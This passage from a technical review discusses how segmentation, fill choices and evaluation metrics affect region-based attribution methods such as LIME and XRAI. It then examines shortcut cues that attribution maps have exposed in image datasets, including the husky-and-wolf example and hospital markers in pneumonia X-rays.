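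SAM's advantage over SLIC depended on the network. SAM led by 56 to 40 on a ResNet-101 and by 82 to 74 on a vision transformer, but only by 67 to 64 on ConvNeXt. When Knab and colleagues instead showed the classifier only the highlighted regions, EfficientNetB4 kept its prediction for 77 images with SAM, 74 with SLIC and 79 with Watershed. SAM also took 28.5 seconds per image, compared with 16.1 for SLIC. In one photograph of a hermit crab on sand, SAM returned the whole image as a single segment, so LIME had no separate regions to compare.

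Two settings in Knab and colleagues' method affect whether small artefacts get their own score. The method discards segments of fewer than 500 pixels and gives their area to the nearest remaining segment, so a copyright tag of 60 by 12 pixels would be kept but one of 40 by 12 would not. It also arranges overlapping segments in a tree and by default scores only the top level, so a logo on a shirt is scored as part of the person wearing it. The user can ask for a second level, but the method divides only the segments that scored highest on the first.

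Chen and colleagues tested SAM in LIMA, their search method, against superpixels from SLICO, a variant of SLIC. The results were mixed.

| Test | Measure | SLICO | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, correct predictions | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.775 | 0.711 |
| Birds, correct predictions | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.056 | 0.083 |
| CLIP, wrong predictions | Peak probability of true class | 0.568 | 0.644 |
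| CLIP, wrong predictions | Insertion | 0.479 | 0.415 |
| ImageBind, wrong predictions | Peak probability of true class | 0.535 | 0.664 |
| ImageBind, wrong predictions | Insertion | 0.468 | 0.424 |

The peak is the highest probability reached when at most a quarter of the image is shown. SAM does well on this measure because one segment can contain a whole object. Chen and colleagues suggest that SAM does worse on insertion because some of its segments are too large and mix evidence for and against the class.

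SAM's segments also fit poorly into a Shapley hierarchy. ShapBPT's Owen recursion needs a tree in which each group divides into parts that do not overlap and together cover the whole group. In an appendix, Rashid and colleagues point out that SAM's segments overlap, leave parts of the image uncovered and have no parent-and-child order. Using the segments as a flat list avoids the need for a tree, but the method then cannot recover details that SAM missed. Rashid and colleagues propose painting the segments onto the image from largest to smallest, so that each pixel belongs to one segment, and then merging neighbouring segments into a tree.

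The number of segments is another obstacle. The images used by Knab and colleagues had about 21 segments each. If all 21 were direct parts of the whole image, computing exact values would take $2^{21}$ runs of the classifier, or about two million. Someone would have to group the segments first, and the grouping affects the scores.

### The blind spot of mean-colour filling

By default, LIME's software hides a superpixel by filling it with its own mean colour, so hiding a perfectly uniform superpixel doesn't change the image. The classifier's output is then the same whether the region is visible or hidden, regardless of which other regions are visible. With this fill, LIME, occlusion and Shapley values all give the region a score of zero, however much the classifier depends on it.

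The blind spot also extends to regions that are not uniform. With mean-colour filling, the formula from Garreau and Mardaoui for linear classifiers can be rewritten as

$$\beta_J=\sum_{u\in J}(\lambda_u-\bar\lambda)(\xi_u-\bar\xi),$$

where $\lambda_u$ and $\xi_u$ are again the weight and value of pixel $u$, and the bars mark averages over the superpixel $J$. Subtracting $\bar\lambda$ makes no difference to the sum because the deviations $\xi_u-\bar\xi$ add up to zero. If all pixels in the region have the same weight, the score is zero no matter how much their values vary. Filling with the mean removes the pattern inside a region but keeps its average colour, so it can't detect a classifier that goes by average colour.

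LIME's two defaults, superpixel segmentation and mean-colour filling, conflict. Superpixel algorithms group pixels of similar colour, and mean-colour filling changes these even-coloured regions least. Smaller superpixels make the problem worse because their pixels are closer to the mean colour.

### Black, grey, blur and generated infill

Different fills give a region different scores. Suppose a patch of snow has 1,000 pixels of brightness 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a linear classifier gives each pixel a weight of 0.004 towards "wolf". Filling the patch with brightness $r$ lowers the wolf score by $4\,(0.9-r)$.

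| Fill | Brightness | Score of the snow |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 3.6 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Mean colour of the patch | 0.9 | 0 |
| Heavy blur, with snow all around | about 0.9 | about 0 |
| Generated infill that paints more snow | about 0.9 | about 0 |
| White | 1 | −0.4 |

These numbers are all correct, but each compares the snow with a different fill, and a map is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which fill was used. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) lists eleven simple fills, including random colours, shuffled pixels and noise, none of which is neutral. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) argues that a grey patch still gives the classifier information, because grey is a colour like any other.

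The patch also creates an image unlike any in training, such as a horse with a grey rectangle over its legs, and the network's output for such an image could be almost anything. A drop in the score may therefore come partly from the missing evidence and partly from the patch itself. A fill can even add the cue that the test is meant to detect. If the classifier responds to the black strip behind a copyright tag, black rectangles elsewhere in the picture may raise the horse score.

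The document experiment hints at how large such effects can be. With text boxes alone, the insertion score was 0.764 and the deletion score was 0.031. When Telnoff and colleagues added the rest of the page as another region that LIME could also black out, insertion fell to 0.179 and deletion worsened to 0.359. The reason is uncertain, but text on a black page looks unlike anything in the training set.

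Several methods try to keep the altered image plausible. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) considered a constant colour, noise and a strong blur as stand-ins for natural changes. Blur avoids hard edges but leaves large shapes and colours in place. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) uses LIME-G, which changes LIME only by having a generative model fill in the hidden superpixels. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) also recommends generated infill, because masked and blurred images are too unrealistic for fields where plausibility matters.

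Generated infill also has limits. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses an image generator to repaint highly ranked patches so that the classifier's prediction changes to its second most likely class. It repaints at most 50% of the image because beyond that the generator often just adds another object. LIME randomly hides about half of the superpixels in a typical sample, so its samples would regularly reach that limit. A generator can also restore a shortcut, since it may well repaint the hidden half of a ruler if the other half is still visible.

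### How much repeated runs of LIME disagree

Telnoff and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well LIME's rankings agree when it draws new random masks for the same image. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also measured how well LIME's linear model fits the classifier's outputs, with 1 meaning an exact fit.

| Regions | Agreement between runs | Fit ($R^2$) |
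|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Agreement mostly falls as the number of regions rises, because more weights have to be estimated from the same samples. The simplest remedy is to use fewer regions, but this can make the map less useful. The 4 × 4 grid is the most consistent, but each cell covers a sixteenth of the page, which is too large to separate a code from the text around it.

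Drawing more samples also helps. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested over 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and scoring formula on three networks. They covered each image twice, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important, and took the difference between the average class probabilities. With random masks, LIME's formula scored 6.8 percentage points with 50 samples, 24.1 with 400 and 25.8 with 4,000 or more. The 50-sample score is low because 49 regions and an intercept make 50 unknowns, which leaves no spare samples to average out the noise. RISE's simple averages reached 16.0 with the same 50 samples. With thousands of samples, the formulas scored between 24.0 and 25.8, and Pihlgren and Främling conclude that segmentation and smoothing matter more than the choice of formula.

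Other remedies change LIME itself. SLIME estimates how many samples a stable result needs, BayLIME adds prior knowledge, and GLIME samples closer to the original image. Knab and colleagues ran each version 16 times per image and measured how much the weights varied. On EfficientNetB4, the standard deviation was between 0.010 and 0.012 for every version and every segmentation. On a ResNet-101, GLIME lowered it from 0.021 to 0.018 with SAM and from 0.018 to 0.015 with Quickshift, while SLIME and BayLIME made no difference. BayLIME ran without any prior knowledge, so this was not a fair test of it. Knab and colleagues conclude that stability depends more on the segmentation than on the version of LIME, but these numbers only weakly support this.

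Another test used SLICE, which discards unreliable superpixels. Over eight runs, an average of 31.3 Quickshift superpixels switched between positive and negative weights, compared with 2.6 SAM segments. Quickshift produced more regions to begin with, and its rankings still had a similarity of 0.97, so many of the switches probably involved weights close to zero.

None of these remedies enables mean-colour filling to measure the influence of a uniform region. Such a region scores zero in every run, so even perfect agreement between runs is not evidence that the score is right.

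### Which artefacts a region can isolate

An artefact can get a region of its own if it has a clear outline and is large enough. The fill then has to remove the artefact.

| Artefact | Can a region isolate it? | Fill that may leave it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag | Yes, most reliably with a text box | Black, if the tag has a black strip |
| Ruler | Yes, although superpixels may split it | Mean colour, which keeps the plain parts |
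| Ink mark | Yes, if it contrasts with the skin | Mean colour, if the ink is even |
| Colour cast | No | Mean colour or blur |
| Blurred photograph | No | Blur |
| Scanner texture | No | Generated infill that copies the texture |

The ink mark is the case most likely to mislead. A superpixel algorithm can outline an evenly coloured mark exactly, and LIME's default fill, the region's mean colour, then leaves the mark unchanged. Running LIME again with a fill that resembles the surrounding skin would show whether the classifier uses the mark.

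Better borders don't help with the last three artefacts, which cover the whole image like the sepia tone in the "retro" example. Suppose a scanner's texture adds 4 points to the score and the image has 49 regions. If the effect is spread evenly, each region gets about 0.08 points, which is easy to overlook. If the classifier can recognise the texture from any five regions, hiding one region at a time doesn't change the score. LIME would have to hide at least 45 of the 49 regions. It hides each region with a probability of one half, so only about four in ten billion masks would hide that many. The texture would then not appear in the map, even if it decided the prediction.

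## Do region methods explain a classifier better than pixel methods?

The answer depends on the test. Nobody knows the correct attribution map for an ordinary trained network, so researchers use indirect tests. They hide pixels in order of their attribution scores, compare the map with the object's outline, build artificial tasks whose answer they know, or ask people which maps they find helpful. Several of these tests favour one kind of map for reasons unrelated to what the classifier uses.

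### Deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion test whether a map ranks pixels in the right order, by blacking out or revealing the top-ranked ones first. Deletion tends to favour pixel maps, because blacking out a few hundred scattered pixels leaves specks unlike anything in the training images, and the class probability may fall sharply even if those pixels contained little evidence. This may be why Guided Backprop did better on deletion than SWAG, which averages the same scores over superpixels. Insertion tends to favour region maps, because scattered pixels on a blank background rarely form anything recognisable, while a connected patch can show a horse's whole head.

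Gevaert and colleagues stop deleting pixels after 15%, so that the image stays closer to the training data. They used this test and about a dozen other metrics to compare 14 attribution methods on eight datasets. On the larger images, coarse methods such as Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP did well on some metrics, and fine-grained methods based on gradients did well on others. On ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM clearly did worse than DeepSHAP, a pixel-level method that estimates Shapley values using reference images, in a test that removes whole superpixels, although such a test might be expected to favor coarse maps. Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP on most of the other metrics in that comparison.

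Insertion and deletion scores also depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. Gevaert and colleagues compared scores computed with random values and with the dataset's average colour. The correlation between the two versions was 0.85 for deletion but only 0.54 for insertion.

Some researchers run deletion twice, once starting with the most important parts and once with the least important, and subtract one area under the curve from the other. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) does this with a vision transformer's 196 image patches. On ImageNet, its method, BiCAM, scored 0.382, compared with 0.369 for AGCAM. AGCAM was slightly better when deletion started with the most important patches, so BiCAM's lead came from its ranking of the unimportant ones. Someone looking for a shortcut cares mostly about the top of the ranking, and the combined score can obscure how well a method does there.

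### Overlap with an object's outline

Overlap tests compare the map with an outline a person has drawn. The Pointing Game only checks whether the map's highest point lies inside the outline or a box around it. Its energy-based version measures the share of total attribution inside.

A map can score well without reflecting the classifier at all. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fixed bright spot in the middle of the image gets nearly perfect Pointing Game scores on datasets of large, centred objects. It also beats most real attribution methods on average precision, another measure of overlap.

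A poor score is also ambiguous, because a faithful map gets one if the classifier relies on a shortcut outside the object. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest tube, so a tube on an X-ray predicts the diagnosis. Much of the tube may lie outside the area a radiologist outlines as abnormal, so a map that correctly showed a classifier relying on the tube would lose points.

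Overlap with human outlines is a good measure of an attribution map only if the classifier is known to use the outlined object. *Saliency-Bench*, a collection of datasets for testing attribution maps, scores faithfulness to the classifier separately from agreement with human outlines.

### Performance Information Curves

Kapishnikov and colleagues designed Performance Information Curves to compare XRAI with other methods. The procedure resembles insertion, but it starts from a blurred photograph instead of a blank one:

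1. Blur the whole photograph.
2. Restore the original pixels where the map's scores are highest. The result looks like a photograph with a sharp subject and a blurred background.
3. Save the result in a lossless format, WebP, and divide the file size by that of the original photograph. This ratio estimates how much information the image contains.
4. Run the classifier on the result, then repeat from step 2 with more pixels restored.
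5. Combine the results for all photographs, plot them against the file-size ratio, and measure the area under the curve.

One version, the Accuracy Information Curve, plots the share of images that the classifier gets right. The other, the Softmax Information Curve, plots the probability of the original class divided by that class's probability for the sharp photograph.

Blurring barely changes an even patch of snow, so restoring the patch adds almost nothing to the file size or the probability. The curve therefore looks much the same whether a map ranks the snow first or last, which makes it a poor test of whether the map finds smooth background cues.

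Kapishnikov and colleagues considered plotting the results against the restored area instead of the file size, but rejected this because it penalises connected regions. A few scattered pixels along an animal's edges can reveal its whole shape, while the same number of pixels in one patch may show only fur.

Measuring restored content by file size instead of area favours connected regions. Lossless compression predicts pixels from their neighbours, and a sharp pixel surrounded by blurred ones is hard to predict. Suppose two maps each restore 2,500 pixels, about 5% of the photograph, and both bring the horse probability to 60% of its original value. The file might be 12% of its original size if the restored pixels form a single patch, and 30% if they are scattered. The maps would then tie when plotted by area, but the patch would score much better when plotted by file size. Neither axis is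 neutral, and the choice matters most when comparing region maps with pixel maps. It matters less between XRAI and Grad-CAM, which both produce connected areas.

### XRAI's results from 2019

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested the methods on ImageNet photographs with two convolutional networks. Higher scores are better.

| Method | ResNet-50, softmax | ResNet-50, accuracy | Inception, softmax | Inception, accuracy |
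|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| IG, four random baselines | 0.623 | 0.636 | 0.595 | 0.638 |
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| Random scores | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |

"XRAI: Better Attributions Through Regions" states that XRAI outperforms all other methods on the softmax and accuracy curves, but Grad-CAM scored higher on the softmax curve for the ResNet-50. XRAI's lead in the two accuracy columns is only 0.001 and 0.003. The results support a tie between XRAI and Grad-CAM, with both well ahead of Integrated Gradients.

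XRAI pools the scores from Integrated Gradients with black and white baselines, so comparing the two methods shows the effect of pooling. Pooling raised the score on the ResNet-50's softmax curve from 0.575 to 0.749. Some of this gain may come from the file-size axis, but the tables don't include the scores by area needed to tell how much. The edge detector ignores the network, yet it beat Integrated Gradients with a black baseline on the ResNet-50's accuracy curve. So the pixel map was very poor, the curve rewards restoring edges, or both.

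XRAI's lead was much clearer on object outlines. Its AUC, a measure of how well the scores separate the object from the background, was 0.836, compared with 0.742 for Grad-CAM and 0.729 for the best version of Integrated Gradients. XRAI builds its map from segments that follow edges in the photograph, which helps it match an outline. Kapishnikov and colleagues treated the similar rankings on outlines and curves as support for the curves. But if connected, object-shaped areas score well on both tests, the rankings would be similar whether or not the maps were faithful.

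### Grids with a known answer

A better test of faithfulness controls which pixels can affect the output. *DiFull*, short for "fully disconnected", does this with a grid of four photographs. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced the design, and *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) applied it to more networks.

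In an ordinary grid test, the network processes four photographs together, and an attribution map for "horse" is scored by the share of its positive attribution that lies on the horse's photograph. A map that spreads attribution evenly across the grid scores 0.25. This test can't prove that a mark on another photograph is wrong, because the network may have found something horse-like there. In DiFull, the network processes each photograph separately, with a separate final classification layer for each. If the horse is at the top left, pixels in the other three photographs cannot influence the network's score for that horse, so any attribution to them is an error. Rao and colleagues also put a second photograph of the same class at the bottom right, to catch methods that mark every horse whether or not the output depends on it.

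They made 2,000 maps per method for each test. Pixel and region methods failed in different places:

| Method | Ordinary grid | DiFull |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Poor, with positive scores all over the grid | Nearly perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Very good | Worse, because it marks both horses |
| Occlusion | Better at later layers than at the image | Good |
| RISE | Poor | Poor |

Integrated Gradients does well on DiFull because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Grad-CAM fails because it averages the gradient into one weight per feature map and applies that weight everywhere, including to the second horse. RISE assigns importance to any pixel that is often visible by chance when the horse is, and 1,000 random masks were too few to average out these coincidences.

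DiFull is a practical version of Sensitivity(b), the condition that an input with no effect should score zero. It detects when a method wrongly marks photographs that don't influence the output, but it doesn't test whether the method correctly ranks the pixels within the photograph that does influence it.

Rao and colleagues also questioned the usual comparison between Grad-CAM and pixel methods. Grad-CAM explains only the last part of the network, from the final feature maps to the class score, while Integrated Gradients normally explains the whole network. When they applied Integrated Gradients to the final feature maps too, it located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. A large part of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore comes from the easier task of explaining only the last part of the network.

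Pooling the scores of nearby pixels can also close the gap. Rao and colleagues blurred the Integrated Gradients map with a Gaussian filter 257 pixels wide, on grids of 448 by 448 pixels. On the network VGG19, the blurred map did better than Grad-CAM on the ordinary grid. It did slightly worse than the unblurred map on DiFull, because blurring spreads scores across the borders between photographs. Pooling can therefore provide much of the benefit of regions without segmentation.

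But this kind of pooling can hide a small artefact. Suppose scores are uniform within a copyright tag of 60 by 12 pixels and within a horse of 200 by 150 pixels. After filtering, the centre of the tag keeps about 3% of its score and the centre of the horse keeps about 70%. The horse would then look more important even if each tag pixel had originally scored ten times as much as each horse pixel. XRAI avoids this problem if one of its segments fits the tag.

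### X-rays and CT scans

Arun and colleagues compared XRAI with seven other gradient-based methods on two sets of chest X-rays, one with outlines of collapsed lungs and one with boxes around signs of pneumonia. They measured how well each map matched the marked areas using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map. They also trained the same network twice and measured how similar each method's maps were for the two trained networks, on a scale where 1 means identical.

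| Measure | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, XRAI | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Overlap, average of the outlines or boxes in other images | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Overlap, network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Similarity after retraining, XRAI | 0.643 | 0.836 |
| Similarity after retraining, SmoothGrad | 0.176 | 0.270 |

XRAI had the best overlap and the most similar maps of the eight methods on both datasets, which is somewhat surprising because Google Cloud advises against using it on X-rays. XRAI was also the only method to beat the average outline or box significantly, even though that average is the same for every patient and uses no classifier. On average, radiologists locate findings on chest X-rays more accurately than Grad-CAM does, especially small or irregular findings.

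XRAI failed another test, in which Arun and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. A method passed if its maps of the same X-ray before and after this change were less alike than its maps of two different X-rays usually are. XRAI and Integrated Gradients failed on both datasets, while Grad-CAM passed on both.

Segment borders probably explain part of this failure. Two XRAI maps of the same X-ray share the same borders even if one of the networks is random, while maps of two different X-rays do not. The shared borders could also explain part of XRAI's high similarity after retraining. XRAI does depend partly on the weights, because its maps overlapped significantly better with the abnormality for the trained network than for the random one. But high similarity between region maps is weaker evidence of a stable explanation than it appears.

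*Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography* (Brocki, Marchadour and colleagues, 2022) examined the pixel scores that go into XRAI. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 to recognise from CT scans whether a patient had received a contrast agent, a substance that makes blood vessels stand out. The network was right on 99.4% of test images. An expert helped outline the relevant areas, such as the heart and aorta, on 290 images.

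Brocki and colleagues applied XRAI's segmentation and ranking to the scores from several pixel methods, then measured how well the top regions matched the outlines using the Dice coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match. They also measured fidelity, the difference in the network's accuracy between hiding the least important pixels first and hiding the most important first. They did this with the original scores and again with their absolute values.

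| Pixel method | Fidelity, original | Fidelity, absolute | Dice with XRAI's regions, original | Dice with XRAI's regions, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black and white (XRAI's default) | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| IG, black | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

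Expected Gradients is a version of Integrated Gradients that uses training images as baselines. With the original scores, XRAI's default matched the outlines less well than SmoothGrad did. The zero fidelity is a bigger problem. Hiding the lowest-scoring pixels hurt the network about as much as hiding the highest-scoring ones, so negative scores also marked evidence for the correct answer. XRAI lets positive and negative scores cancel within a segment, which discarded useful information on this network. Brocki and colleagues suggest that the same kind of cancellation could explain why taking absolute values made Expected Gradients worse.

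The study doesn't establish whether pooling made the maps more faithful, because it measured fidelity only on the pixel scores. Methods also ranked differently on Dice and fidelity. With absolute values, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline had the second-best Dice score but the lowest fidelity of any method except random scores.

### Vision transformers

Most of these comparisons used convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and repeatedly exchanges information between them, so some of its attribution methods score patches directly. *DAVE* (2026) enlarges these patch maps to image size, then compares them with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad by deleting pixels.

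*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on a ResNet-50 and seven transformers or hybrid networks, using the same 1,000 photographs throughout. The first three columns below give Pointing Game scores, where higher is better. The other three give Max-Sensitivity, the largest change in the map after a small change to the image, where lower is better.

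| Network | IG, pointing | LIME, pointing | RISE, pointing | IG, change | LIME, change | RISE, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.31 | 0.33 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 1.11 | 1.68 | 0.19 |
| Swin-B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 1.11 | 1.90 | 0.27 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 1.09 | 1.79 | 0.28 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.21 | 3.18 | 0.33 |
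| MobileViT | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.50 | 0.44 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.27 | 0.27 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.75 | 1.63 | 0.22 |

LIME located the object much better than Integrated Gradients on four of the transformers, but the test was easy because the target box around the object covered 59% of the photograph on average, and a random point landed in it 61% of the time. On a stricter test that used the object's exact outline and the energy-based score, Grad-CAM fell from 1.00 to 0.51 on Swin-B, where an even map would score 0.18. Nishankar and colleagues report the stricter score only for plain gradient methods and the Grad-CAM family, so LIME's lead may not hold on that test.

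The stability results don't favour regions in general. LIME's maps changed more than those from Integrated Gradients on seven of the eight networks, possibly because a small change to the image can also move the superpixel borders. RISE was very stable, but so was SmoothGrad, which scores single pixels and had values between 0.24 and 0.70. Both methods average over many altered copies of the image, which is a more likely source of stability than the use of regions.

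Rankings of methods also transferred poorly from one network to another, with an average correlation of 0.35. Grad-CAM was at or near the top on most networks but fell to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, below the score for a random point. The two papers by Nishankar and colleagues give different explanations for this drop. *HiLRP* attributes it to the lack of a final feature map, but *Does Explainability Transfer?* found that the network does have one, 7 by 7 in size, and suggests that its values are too evenly spread.

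Both papers found that Faithfulness Correlation, a widely used metric, hardly separates good methods from bad ones on these networks. It measures whether hiding random sets of pixels changes the output more when those pixels have higher attribution scores. *Does Explainability Transfer?* used sets of 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the photograph, so the output probably changed very little. Gevaert and colleagues had made a similar metric much less noisy, particularly on large images, by hiding random sets of superpixels instead of pixels.

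In *HiLRP*, Nishankar and colleagues replace the noisy score with a measure of how well attributions agree with Shapley values for segments, estimated from 64 random segment orders on each of 50 images. These values are a more informative reference for region-level questions, but they depend on how the image is segmented and what fills the removed segments.

### What regions gain and lose

The clearest advantage of region methods is that their maps are easier to read, which the students who tried ShapBPT appreciated. But a map that people like may not help them. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which eye specialists rated Guided Backprop highly, despite its known faults. They also cite a study in which clinicians who saw a prediction with a map did no better than those who saw only the prediction.

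Pooling also reduces random noise, and the results from XRAI and the blurred maps suggest that this helps locate large objects, but pooling removes the detail inside each segment. No comparison here shows that region methods are more faithful in general.

XRAI already computes a pixel map, so examining it alongside the regions takes little extra work. If XRAI ranks a corner of the horse photograph first, the pixel map may show whether the high scores follow the tag's lettering or are scattered across the grass. Scores that follow the lettering don't prove that the classifier uses the tag, but they do suggest a specific cue to test.

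## Which shortcuts have attribution maps shown in image datasets?

Attribution maps have highlighted snow, metal tokens, bird feeders and other cues unrelated to the task. In many of these cases, the researchers had planted the shortcut or already suspected one, and the map showed them where it was. The most convincing cases also have other evidence, such as a drop in performance on images from elsewhere or a changed prediction after someone edited the cue.

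### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues built the best-known example on purpose. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear model, on features from an early layer of the Inception network. Early layers mostly respond to edges and patches of colour, so the classifier probably had little chance of learning what a wolf looks like. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

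Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people would notice the shortcut by showing ten photographs and the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told wolves from huskies, then answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's maps for the same photographs.

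| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The maps seem to have helped, but 12 students had suspected the snow without them, probably because the two errors made it easy to guess. Developers looking at a real classifier rarely get ten photographs that include one revealing error of each kind. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without maps, so the second look may explain some of the change. The experiment is good evidence that a map can make people aware of a shortcut, but not that LIME finds shortcuts in ordinary datasets, because this shortcut was planted.

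In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) raised a different objection, that snow filled with its mean colour still looks like snow, so LIME may miss its effect. They ran LIME on the husky photograph with another network, Inception v3, which labelled it "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. They divided the photograph into 11 segments and used the same random masks with two fills.

| Fill | Weight of segment 3 | Weight of segment 7 | "Eskimo dog" with only segment 3 visible |
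|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0.409 | 0.326 | 77% |
| Black | 0.299 | 0.332 | 9% |

Changing the fill reversed the order of the two most important segments. The network's top answer became "Siberian husky", at 59%, when only segment 3 was visible and the rest was filled with black. Mean-colour filling left the outlines of the hidden segments visible, and Sokol and Flach suggest that these edges were enough for the network to recognise the dog.

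This is a good reason to distrust any single LIME map, but it weakens the original experiment less. Ribeiro and colleagues describe filling hidden segments with grey. If they did use the mean colour, LIME would more likely have understated the importance of the snow than shown importance that wasn't there. Inception v3 was also never trained on the 20 selected photographs, so its behaviour is weak evidence about the planted classifier. The best evidence that the planted classifier used the background is its predictions on the 60 extra photographs. Those predictions don't show whether the cue was snow or just brightness at the bottom of the picture, and neither does a map that highlights the snow.

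### Hospital markers in pneumonia X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals. The team collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

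Zech and colleagues measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gets 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Tested on each training hospital separately, it got 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Much of the 0.931 therefore probably came from telling the two hospitals apart.

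To test this, they assembled five training sets, each with 20,000 patients split evenly between the two hospitals. All five had the same overall rate of pneumonia, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
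| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did at the two hospitals, but it did worse in Indiana than with balanced training data. The numbers in the last column are imprecise because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain without a shortcut.

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. It was correct for 99.95% of X-rays from the NIH and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. They used this network to make class activation maps for 100 NIH X-rays. These maps are coarse grids like those of Grad-CAM, here with 7 by 7 cells. Corners of the image stood out, and in individual X-rays the map highlighted a metal token that technicians place there to mark the left or right side of the body.

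The maps identified the token as a specific cue, though not the only one, and the researchers already knew that the network could recognise the hospital. On average, about 36 of the 49 cells were each sufficient to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would probably have made little difference. The maps also explain the hospital network, not the pneumonia network. The results from the five training sets show that pneumonia networks exploit differences between hospitals, but not that they do so through the token.

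Zech and colleagues found another cue by looking through the images themselves, without a map. A network could tell whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, with no errors in more than 6,000 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's X-rays had distinctive text and inverted colours, so that air appeared white. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so a network could use these visual differences to help predict it even within one hospital.

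### COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 very accurately in chest X-rays. They took all their positive training images from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this setup with 408 positive X-rays from a collection of figures in scientific publications and other online images, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH.

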